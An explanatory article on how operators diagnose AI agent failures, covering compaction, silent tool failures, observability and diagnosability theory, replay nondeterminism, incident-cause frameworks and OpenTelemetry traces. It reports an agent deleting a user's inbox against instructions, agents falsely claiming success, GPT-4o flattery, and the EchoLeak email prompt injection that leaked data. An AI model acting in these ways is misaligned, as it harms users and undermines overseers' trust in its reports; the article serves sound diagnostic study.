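# Logs, dashboards and automatic explanations for diagnosing AI failures

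## What it takes to diagnose a failed AI system

Diagnosing a failed AI system means finding out what state it was in when it failed and why it did what it did. This is the job of the operator, the person who monitors the system or is called when it breaks. Operators seldom see the failure happen, so they work from the data the system saved, as their tools display it, and sometimes from an explanation generated by another program. Someone therefore has to work out beforehand how to record, display and explain the system's state.

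Engineers faced all three tasks long before language models existed. NASA's draft handbook on spacecraft fault management (2012) defines "state determination" and "fault diagnosis" separately. AI systems make these tasks harder, especially because their failures can be harder to notice. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, while a system built on a language model can continue without any sign of failure and deliver a wrong or unsafe result many steps later.

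### How an agent runs

Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models run in a loop of reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model reads and writes tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text. It returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or searching a database. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request, and a single task can take hundreds of calls.

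Codex resends the history with every request because the model keeps no memory between calls. A copy of the prompt at step 9 therefore gives an operator nearly everything the model had to go on at that step. The history also includes the model's earlier reasoning, but the operator can read only a summary of it because OpenAI's server returns the original in encrypted form.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the history gets close to that limit, the harness replaces the history with something shorter, a step engineers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is the fraction of the limit at which the harness acts. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and α at 0.8, the harness would compact at 160,000. After that,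 the model receives only the compacted version, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) stresses that whatever was discarded no longer reaches it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. Task scores barely changed when the experimenters forced models with million-token windows to compact early, so a test that scores only the finished product would miss the loss. A well-known case from February 2026 fits this pattern. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she said so. It deleted her entire inbox, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Yue's diagnosis, which Willison quoted on his weblog, was that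 the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which removed her instruction.

The text in the context is only one part of an agent's state. A full account has five:

- The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its version. Together with the input they determine the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes that input.
- The text in the context: instructions, messages, earlier reasoning, tool results.
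- The sampling settings. The model gives each possible next token a probability and the software draws one. A setting called temperature governs the draw, and at zero the software simply takes the likeliest token.
- The harness, with its code, templates, tool list and compaction threshold. Small things count. An early bug in Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which means that two runs of the same task could start from different prompts.
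- The outside world: the files, databases and websites that the agent reads and changes.

Running a failed task again is a poor substitute for a record of the original run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time. So an operator who reruns a failed task three times and sees three successes has not learned much. The original failure could reflect a real defect, chance, a condition in the environment or some mixture, and Huo and colleagues note that developers often cannot tell which. The environment may also have changed since the failure. An operator would like a snapshot, which is a copy of the state at one moment, and a replay, which is a new run that starts from recorded state and either reproduces what happened or varies it on purpose.

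### An invented example

In this invented and deliberately simple case, a customer of an online shop has ordered the same printer twice, as order A and order B. On Monday the shop's database lists A as the duplicate. On Tuesday the customer changes the delivery address on A and decides to keep it, which makes B the duplicate. On Wednesday the customer asks the shop's agent to cancel the duplicate order. The agent's run takes twelve steps, four of which matter.

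| Step | What happened | What the software logged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The search tool returned Monday's copy of the record, which bore Monday's date | Tool call succeeded |
| 6 | The harness compacted the history; the summary kept "order A is the duplicate" and dropped the date | Compaction completed |
| 9 | The agent cancelled order A | Tool call succeeded |
| 12 | The agent reported that it had cancelled the duplicate | Run completed |

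A failure is behaviour, as seen from outside, that departs from what the system should do. Here, the failure is the cancellation of order A. A fault is the defect or condition that caused the failure, and the search tool's outdated copy is an obvious candidate. An anomaly is a reading or behaviour that departs from what is usual. This run might contain no anomaly, since it took twelve steps with ordinary response times and no retries, and an alarm for unusual readings would then miss the failure. The same alarm would go off for a run that took twice as long because of a slow network but cancelled the right order, which is an anomaly without a failure.

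The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. Between a fault and a failure they place an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure later. In the example, the error is in the agent's context from step 3 onwards, and the customer cannot notice anything before step 9. Faults can also be dormant. The search tool's copy was out of date for every customer, but it did no harm until someone asked about a record that had changed since the copy was made.

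They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so naming the fault is a judgement, and another investigator may judge differently. They also allow that a system can fail because its specification did not adequately describe what it was for. If nobody at the shop wrote down that the agent must check a record's age, the engineers may well disagree about whether the defect is in the agent or in its instructions.

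Usage of these terms varies. NASA calls unexpected performance an anomaly and unacceptable performance a failure, which is close to the sense above. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies "anomaly" to anything before, during or after a run that interrupts the task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively, much of which would be called a fault elsewhere. Counts of "anomalies" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

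### Why there is often no error message

The loop itself is part of the reason. Each turn in Codex ends when the model produces a message for the user, and the harness treats that message as the end of the work. A message such as "I cancelled the duplicate" ends the run whether or not it is true.

The tools an AI agent uses can also fail without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to query them. For at least one such query, 11 of the 15 returned the wrong content with the web's standard success code, 200. In a typical case, the database ignores a misnamed filter and counts every record instead of a few; the worst count was 691 times too large. The team then planted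 silent faults in a test system and ran agents built on seven openly available models. With no safeguard, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. Because this figure covers only runs with a fault, it does not estimate how often silent faults occur in ordinary use.

The bad responses were well formed and consistent with themselves, so even a log that stored every one of them in full would not have revealed the problem. The team caught the faults with extra queries. The number of records that meet conditions X and Y, plus the number that meet X but not Y, has to equal the number that meet X, and a database that drops the filter for Y breaks this equation. When the agents received the suspect result with a plain warning attached, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong, and 40% of those wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the harness withheld the suspect number,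 the share of wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then answered that they could not determine the count.

Step 12 of the example resembles what Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. Advani examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (35.6%) ended with a false claim of success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where a simulated user could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checking helps, though only one domain allowed it. Advani identified claims of success with a pattern search for phrases such as "successfully" in the closing message, which agreed with human readers in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases. The models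 date from around the end of 2025, so the exact shares may no longer hold. Advani also had language models judge the runs, but they were not much help because confident closing messages biased them towards a verdict of "completed".

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where news items should have been, and the model turned it into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Wu counted only incidents with a silent phase, so the 70% does not describe failures in general. Wu and an AI assistant also both ran the system and classified its incidents.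 The study is still quite convincing evidence that such silent failures can occur.

### What the operator asks

An operator who learns that the wrong printer order is gone will want to know what happened, where it first went wrong, why, whether it is still happening and what to do about it.

The transcript, the ordered record of one run with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results, shows only part of what happened. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop example, the last line of the transcript is false, and only the shop's order table can show that.

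There is more than one reasonable answer to where the run first went wrong. A fresh record at step 3 would have prevented the failure, as would a second look-up just before step 9. A summary that kept the date might also have prevented it. Huo and colleagues instead ask when the failure became inevitable. The first wrong input arrived at step 3, but the agent could have recovered at any point until the cancellation. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for naming the component and step responsible for a failure. Theory can state exactly the conditions under which a record can single out one cause.

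Explaining why a system failed usually means identifying several causes that acted together. Wu's reports list a trigger for each incident, an amplifier that spread the damage and a concealer that hid it. Here the stale record would be the trigger, the lost date the amplifier and the cheerful final report the concealer. An operator may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The value of that text, or of an explanation a second model writes afterwards, depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what caused the behaviour.

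One transcript cannot show whether the problem is still happening. If the search tool is still reading Monday's copy, other customers may be losing orders now. To find out, an operator needs telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that a running system sends out. A trace records one request as a tree of timed operations.

The right fix depends on the other answers, so a wrong diagnosis can let the failure recur. Reinstating order A repairs the damage for one customer. Refreshing the search tool's copy removes one fault but leaves a harness that will drop the next important date. At this stage, how the logs are displayed matters as much as what they record, because a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Here, the one line that explains the cancelled order is a date in a tool result near the top.

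### Kinds of evidence

Research on how well people and programs answer these questions takes several forms, each with different weaknesses. Theoretical work can prove whether a given record is enough to identify a cause, but under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Designs, standards and laws show what engineers and legislators want systems to record, but not whether anyone can use those records. Operating data from training clusters and serving fleets give real failure rates, but only for companies that choose to publish them.

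Benchmarks score a diagnostic method against a known answer, which is only as good as the annotator who supplied it or the fault that was planted. Experiments on models come closest to establishing cause, because researchers can alter the reasoning text or the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, but they usually use tasks much tidier than a shop's order system. Only experiments with people can measure whether a dashboard or an explanation makes an operator faster or more accurate. Interviews record what engineers say they do and what they complain about. Incident reports trace a real failure from cause to consequence, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed, and their writers often work for the organisation that had the failure.

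## Theory: when a record is enough to recover the cause

An operator can recover only the parts of a system's state that affected the record. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by their sensor readings, makes this precise. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs alone. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability for linear systems, where checking it takes a few lines of algebra.

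### Recovering the state from a log

Suppose a list of n numbers, x(t), describes the state of a system at time t. The state changes by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), where A is a fixed matrix (a grid of numbers). The log contains only y(t) = Cx(t), where the matrix C determines which parts of the state, or combinations of them, the sensors measure. The operator knows A, C and the readings y(0), y(1), y(2) and so on, but not the starting state x(0), from which the operator could calculate every later state.

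The first reading equals Cx(0), the second equals Cx(1) = CAx(0), and the third equals CA²x(0), so each reading gives another equation for the same unknown, x(0). To check whether there are enough equations, the operator stacks C, CA and so on up to CA^(n−1) into one matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent rows. Exactly one starting state fits the log if the rank is n, and infinitely many do if it is lower. Readings after the first n cannot raise the rank, because A^n and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower ones.

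For example, a cart rolls along a track at constant velocity. Its state is its position p and velocity v, and each time step adds v to p, so A = [[1,1],[0,1]].

- If the log records position, C = [1,0] and CA = [1,1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2. The first two readings are p and p + v, and the difference between them is the velocity. Readings of 5 and 8 mean that the cart started at 5 and moves 3 units per tick.
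- If the log records velocity, C = [0,1] and CA = [0,1]. The same row appears twice and the rank is 1. The log reads 3, 3, 3 wherever the cart started, and a million more readings would not reveal its position.

So an operator can sometimes infer a quantity that nobody logged, but even a very long log can lack essential information. In the second case, one position reading would help more than any amount of extra velocity data.

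The rank test assumes that the operator knows the rule exactly and that the readings contain no error. With real sensors, the operator can recover the state only approximately. If each position reading can be off by 1, a velocity calculated from two consecutive readings can be off by 2 per tick, but one calculated from readings ten ticks apart can be off by only 0.2. A longer log improves the estimate here because the system is observable.

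### Language models and hidden text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether a language model is observable. The rank test does not apply to such a model, so they used a different argument. They treat the state as a window of the last c tokens. Each step drops the oldest token and adds the newly generated one. Someone reading the output therefore knows the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole window after c steps. A reader who also has the starting text knows the state from the beginning. The result is nearly trivial for a model that keeps no memory between calls.

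A record is not enough to recover the cause when part of the text is hidden. Most commercial systems put a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tested 100 hidden prompts of one token each on two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with each model always choosing the most likely next token. Even after 100 tokens of output, about 35% of the hidden states in GPT-2 and about 20% in LLaMA-2-7B had produced identical text. They then used an optimisation procedure to find a user prompt that would expose the differences. In a test on GPT-2, this cut the largest group of indistinguishable states to 1% of the total, still more than one state.

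They also built a hidden prompt that affects the answer only after its opening. When a user asked LLaMA-2-7B whether language models are dangerous, the answer began with the same words as it would have without the hidden prompt, then directed the reader to a link. Someone who saw only the first sentence could not have known whether the hidden prompt was present.

The percentages come from old models and one-token prompts, so they are a poor guide to a current model with a long system prompt. Whatever the percentages, the same record can be complete for the developer and incomplete for the customer, as with the encrypted reasoning in Codex. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) mention a public example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.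 A user could have saved every word of such a conversation without finding the cause.

### Recovering a fault instead of the whole state

Often the operator doesn't need to know the system's entire state, only whether a particular fault has occurred. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) studies this narrower problem for systems that move from one distinct event to the next. The log records some kinds of event and misses others, including the fault. The fault is diagnosable if there is some number N such that, once the fault has happened and N more events have followed, every history consistent with the log contains the fault.

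For example, suppose the search tool in the invented printer shop, when healthy, alternates between answering a query and refreshing its copy of the database, and logs each action. If the refresh job dies, that fault is not logged, but the log will then show "query, query", a sequence that a healthy tool never produces. The operator can be certain of the fault after at most two further events, so it is diagnosable with N = 2.

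Now suppose the refresh job still runs on schedule and writes "refreshed" every time, but no longer copies anything. The log still alternates between "query" and "refreshed", just as it would if the job were working. The operator can't tell the two cases apart from the log, however long they wait, so the fault is not diagnosable. It would be diagnosable if the main database put a new serial number on each copy it sent out and the tool logged that number, because a repeated number would reveal the fault at the next refresh.

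This standard is strict because it requires a fixed bound. Suppose the shop also logs customers' complaints about wrongly cancelled orders, and only this fault can cause such a complaint. The fault does no harm until a customer asks about a record that has changed, and in principle that could take for ever. So no N works, and the fault fails the test even though most shops would eventually receive a complaint and discover it.

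For a system with finitely many states, a program can check diagnosability by looking for a pair of histories, one with the fault and one without, that produce the same log forever. If it finds such a pair, no bound exists. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2009) reviews the methods and extends the link between diagnosability and a fixed bound to timed automata, which model the time between events as well as their order. Timing matters in practice because a late or missing event is often the only sign that something has stopped.

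The method is hard to apply to agents because somebody has to list the possible events and faults in advance. Engineers can probably do this for a harness and its tools, but nobody can do it for everything a language model might write. The method is still useful for the ordinary software around the model, as the printer case shows. A run that used an up-to-date record and cancelled the right order would have produced the same log lines as the failed run, so the stale record is not diagnosable from that log. It would be diagnosable if the log line for the search also included the record's date and the date of the order's last change.

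Under the usual test, which Wang and colleagues state formally, a step qualifies as the cause if correcting it alone would have made the run succeed. More than one step can pass this test, so knowing the full history may still leave several candidates.

### The price of storing activations

The text in an agent's state takes little storage, but the activations take much more. Some questions about a failure concern the activations, such as whether the model had computed something that it never wrote down. A model with 80 layers might produce a vector of 8,192 numbers at each layer for every token. At 2 bytes per number, storing one vector per layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token. The table compares this with other things an operator might save, assuming about 4 bytes of text per token.

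| What the operator saves | Per token | For a run of 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text | About 4 bytes | About 400 KB |
| The probability of each token the model chose | 4 bytes | 400 KB |
| One vector from a single layer | 16 KB | 1.6 GB |
| One vector from each of the 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 131 GB |

The activations take up more than 300,000 times as much space as the text. A thousand such runs a day would add 131 terabytes, not counting the intermediate results inside each layer.

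Storing activations may be unnecessary for diagnosing a failure after the event. The text and the weights determine the activations, so anyone who has both can recompute the 131 GB of activations from the 400 KB of text when a run fails, and need not store any for the runs that succeed. A monitor that reads activations in order to stop a run needs them during the run, but it can discard them immediately afterwards.

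### Whether replay can take the place of storage

Replay can mean either recomputation or a rerun. In recomputation, an investigator feeds the stored text, including the model's own output, back through the model and reads the activations without letting it choose new tokens. In a rerun, the investigator restarts the agent from a recorded state and lets it write and act afresh. The argument for relying on replay is stronger for recomputation, but both kinds need the exact text that the model received.

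Compaction makes that text easy to lose. In the printer case, the model at step 9 had only the summary without the date. An investigator who recomputes step 9 from the full transcript gives the model Monday's date, which it did not have at that step. In a rerun from the same transcript, the agent might well notice the old date and check the record again, which would wrongly suggest that the harness was not at fault. The operator needs the prompt as the harness sent it, for every call. Saving every prompt in full takes little storage, since three hundred calls with an average prompt of 50,000 tokens make 15 million tokens, or about 60 MB. Saving only the additions and each new summary would take far less.

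The text may also have been deleted by the time anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. There are good privacy reasons for these agreements, but they leave nothing to replay unless the customer has kept a copy.

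The next assumption, that the same text and weights always give the same numbers, doesn't quite hold in practice. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which a neural network adds up its long lists of numbers can affect the result. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

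Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI laboratory, traces most of the variation in a model's output for the same input to changes in how many requests the server processes at once. Engineers had commonly blamed the parallel cores of graphics chips, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. An identical batch produces identical results every time, but no single user knows or controls what else is in the batch. In control theory terms, the load on the server is part of the state, and the transcript doesn't record it.

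The effect on a rerun can be large. Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

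The laboratory then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines, up from 26. The engineers had not tried hard to make them fast, so the slowdown could shrink. Even these routines are guaranteed to give identical results only on the same hardware and software versions, so the operator would have to record and preserve both.

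Recomputation avoids the worst of this because the text is fixed, so a near-tie between two tokens cannot change the tokens that follow. Rounding can still differ because the model originally wrote the text one token at a time, whereas a replay normally reads it all at once, and the two can group the additions differently. Thinking Machines gives the example of software that works in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs five blocks (three and two) to process 80 earlier tokens and 48 new ones separately, but only four to process all 128 together.

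A Thinking Machines experiment, run for another purpose, gives a rough idea of the size of the discrepancy. In reinforcement learning, one program generates text with a model and a second recomputes the probabilities of that text under the same weights, much as an investigator would. The laboratory measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree exactly. It stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in a stable training run with ordinary software, and was zero throughout when the routines were matched.

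*Chaos in reason* (2026) offers a reason why small differences might sometimes grow. It treats a language model as a system whose internal state changes step by step as it generates text. The attention mechanism, by which each token's computation draws on the other tokens, can amplify small disturbances, while normalisation keeps the numbers within bounds. Because the analysis follows the model during generation, it applies more directly to reruns than to recomputation.

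A discrepancy of this size is probably harmless for most diagnostic questions. For example, rounding in the last digits is unlikely to change the answer to whether the model at step 9 treated order A as the duplicate. It matters more when the failure depended on a near-tie, as in the 8 answers out of 1,000 that diverged. One precaution would be to save the probability of each chosen token, which takes only 400 KB per long run. If the replay gives clearly different probabilities, the investigator knows that something in the set-up has changed.

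All of this assumes that the model still exists and the investigator has access to it. Ezell and colleagues point out that a reconstruction needs the same model version and runtime environment as the incident, and that outside investigators may need access to the model's internals, which only the developer can give. They suggest supervised access on the developer's premises, or special interfaces that expose part of the internals. A shop that rents a model over the internet never had the weights, and it cannot rerun the model once the developer withdraws it.

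Stored activations would seldom help that shop, since developers do not normally share them. The better remedy is for the developer to keep the weights of retired models permanently. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of weights as 12 × layers × width², which is about 64 billion for the model above, or 129 GB at 2 bytes each. Storing them therefore takes about as much space as storing the activations of one long run.

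Recomputation uses the tool results already in the text, so the outside world does not affect it. The outside world may be the biggest obstacle to a rerun, though, because the agent calls the tools again. If an engineer restarts the printer agent on Thursday, the search tool may have refreshed its copy by then, in which case the agent will cancel the right order and the engineer may conclude that the failure was a fluke. A rerun against the live database could also cancel a second real order.

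One way round this is to feed the agent the recorded tool results, but that works only while it makes the same calls as before. If the new run makes a call the old run didn't, there is no recorded answer, and a test of a proposed fix is meant to make the agent act differently. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Developers can do this for the shop's own database, but not for somebody else's website.

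The argument against storing activations is sound for a developer that keeps the exact prompts, the old weights and the old serving software, and that can tolerate small rounding differences. Customers and outside investigators usually lack at least one of these. They are mostly missing text, access and records of the outside world at the time, none of which an archive of activations would contain.

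### Three kinds of cause

Once the state is recovered, the investigator still has to decide what kind of cause to look for. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework, adapted from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, that separates system, contextual and cognitive causes. System causes, such as the agent's training or standing instructions, are the same in every use of the agent. Contextual causes come from the particular task and surroundings. Cognitive causes are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. In the framework, these flaws are the most immediate causes of the incident and arise from the system and the context.

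| Cause | What it covers | Information specific to it | In the printer case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | System prompt, harness logs, design documents, change logs | Compaction code that dropped the date |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, available information | User's request, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, tool errors and tool state | The search tool's outdated copy |
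| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | None | The agent's failure to check the record's age |

The activity logs also contain three items that help diagnose all three causes: the model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. These are the only logged evidence about cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning text does not always match the reasoning behind the action, so the evidence for cognitive errors is the weakest of the three. Sampling settings and access to the model also help with all three causes, mainly because they let investigators reconstruct the incident.

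In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. The evidence for a system cause like this is in the change log, not in any transcript, and OpenAI offered only a hypothesis even with full access to its own records.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a security hole in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot, as a case study. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the hole after researchers reported it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a request from the user, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Both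 histories fit the available record, so this is a failure of diagnosability in the sense of Sampath and colleagues. If the model confused the two sources, developers should mark outside text more clearly, but that repair would do little if the model recognised the commands as malicious and still obeyed. The missing evidence is the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text.

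The paper proposes the framework but does not test whether investigators who use it reach better conclusions or agree more often. Listing an item as useful information means only that it could help, which is a much weaker claim than a proof of diagnosability. The categories also overlap, as the paper notes. For example, a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses what the task is.

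The cognitive category needs the most care. Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as visible flaws in output or behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do. This is prudent, but it means that labelling an error as cognitive can do little more than restate the failure. In the printer case, "The agent did not check the record's age" is true but explains little. The category is more useful when the investigator applies it to a particular step. At step 3, the date was in the context and the agent did not use it, which is an error of observation. By step 9, the date was no longer in the context, and the agent drew a conclusion from insufficient information. The framework lists this as an error of understanding, and a better summary might have prevented it. An investigator who has only the full transcript, and not the prompt that the harness sent at step 9, would mistake this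 second error for an error of observation.

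## Recorder designs, standards and laws

An investigator can use only the records that somebody arranged to keep before the failure. Aviation has long relied on flight recorders, and *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots. It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot had caused an accident. An agent built on a rented language model has no single place for such a recorder. In the printer case, the developer runs the model, the shop runs the harness and a third company might run the search tool, so each can record only part of the run.

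### The printer run as a trace

The nearest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry so that one company's tools can read data from another company's software. Its conventions for generative AI name the operations in an agent's run and the fields that describe each one. AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, describes the resulting tree of spans, or timed operations. The top one, `invoke_agent`, contains all the others. Each call to the model adds a span named `chat`, and each use of a tool adds one named `execute_tool`. The table shows part of the printer run in this form, with invented names for the agent and its tools. Arrows mark the spans nested inside the first one. Every span also has a start and end time.

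| Span | Fields available by default | Opt-in fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent shop_assistant` | Agent's name and version, conversation ID, model, token counts | Standing instructions, messages |
| → `chat` (before step 3) | Model requested, model that replied, temperature, token counts, reason the reply ended | Prompt, reply, list of tools |
| → `execute_tool search_orders` (step 3) | Tool's name, ID of the call | Search terms; the record, with Monday's date |
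| → `chat` (before step 9) | As for the earlier model call | Prompt containing the summary without the date; request to cancel order A |
| → `execute_tool cancel_order` (step 9) | Tool's name, ID of the call | Order number |
| → `chat` (step 12) | As for the earlier model calls | Claim that the agent cancelled the duplicate |

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* required only two fields on every span for a model call, the name of the operation and the provider of the model. It recommended temperature and token counts but did not require them. For a tool call, it required only the operation's name in all cases, though Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the releases, reports that release 1.41 requires the span's name to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the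 agent's version only when it is available, so an operator may not be able to tell which version was running.

The error field applies only when an operation ends in an error. The search at step 3 ended normally, so its span looks like that of any successful search.

The right-hand column stays empty unless the developer turns on the capture of this content. OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive, and a company may want stricter access rules for them than for response times. A developer who wants the text can write it onto the spans or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for live systems where volume or privacy is a concern. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in, so the default recording would omit the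 only date that explains the failure, which is in a tool result.

With the default settings, the outdated record is no easier to diagnose from the trace than from the shop's original log. Traces are much better for diagnosing slowness. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, where the cause could be the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. The start and end times in the trace usually make the cause obvious.

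If the shop had opted in to recording the text, the operator could read the search terms, Monday's record, the summary without the date and the request to cancel order A. To see where the run first went wrong, they would also need to know when the customer changed the order, which is recorded in the shop's database but not in the trace. The trace shows the order of events but not which of them mattered, so the operator still wouldn't know the cause or which repair to choose.

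The operator needs many traces to find out whether the problem is still happening. They can list every recent run in which `cancel_order` followed `search_orders`, but that list also includes all the correct cancellations. If the shop had added a custom field for the age of the record, the operator could find the doubtful ones with one query.

The operations that OpenTelemetry had defined by April 2026 did not include compaction. If the harness asks a model to write the summary, the trace may contain one more `chat` span, with nothing to mark it as a compaction. AAIF mentions that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, goes further than the conventions with a plugin that exports spans for assembling the context. An operator without such a plugin can still infer from the token counts that a compaction happened, but not what it removed. If the model's input grows steadily to 160,000 tokens and the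 next call has 15,000, the harness has almost certainly shortened the history.

The conventions also keep changing. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", meaning it has not yet declared them stable. They have moved to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's site. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and notes that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which sells software for running agents, but openly describes how unfinished the conventions are.

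Such changes can mislead an operator. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, software written for release 1.36 or earlier keeps sending the old fields unless a developer switches it over. A search for the new field can therefore miss some of a company's agents without showing an error. The recorded provider may also be wrong, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software can only record the provider as best it can determine.

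The same release changed how traces store conversations. Earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event, and according to Greptime, long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search. The later design keeps the messages together, on the span or in a single event. An operator is therefore more likely to find the whole prompt for step 9 in one place, unless the software has shortened it, which the conventions allow.

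Spans also exist only where someone has installed software to record them. Many companies route their model calls through a gateway, a server that applies common rules and tracks costs. Wang points out that a gateway can record the calls that pass through it but not the planning, retrieval or local tools inside the harness. MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has conventions for carrying a trace from one to the other. If both the agent and the search tool were instrumented, the printer trace might continue into the tool and show that it had read from its copy instead of the main database. Otherwise, the trace stops at the tool call.

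A gap in telemetry is hard to notice because, as OpenTelemetry's blog points out, an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A regular message confirming that the recorder is working would distinguish the two cases.

The conventions include an event for an evaluation result, with a score, a label and an explanation. The shop could write a small program that compares the agent's closing claim with the order table and attaches "wrong order cancelled" to the run. The failure would then be visible in the trace, but only because the shop's program had detected it. In general, a specification defines what software should record and under what name, but it does not show whether the record helps anyone diagnose a failure.

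### Going back to a checkpoint

An operator can restart a run from a checkpoint, which a trace alone doesn't allow. The harness saves a checkpoint before each decision, which for an agent means before each call to the model. The checkpoint contains what the harness needs to resume: the prompt, the sampling settings, the model and harness versions, the list of tools, and a copy of the files and records that the agent could read or change. To test a suspected cause, an engineer restores a checkpoint, changes one element and resumes the run.

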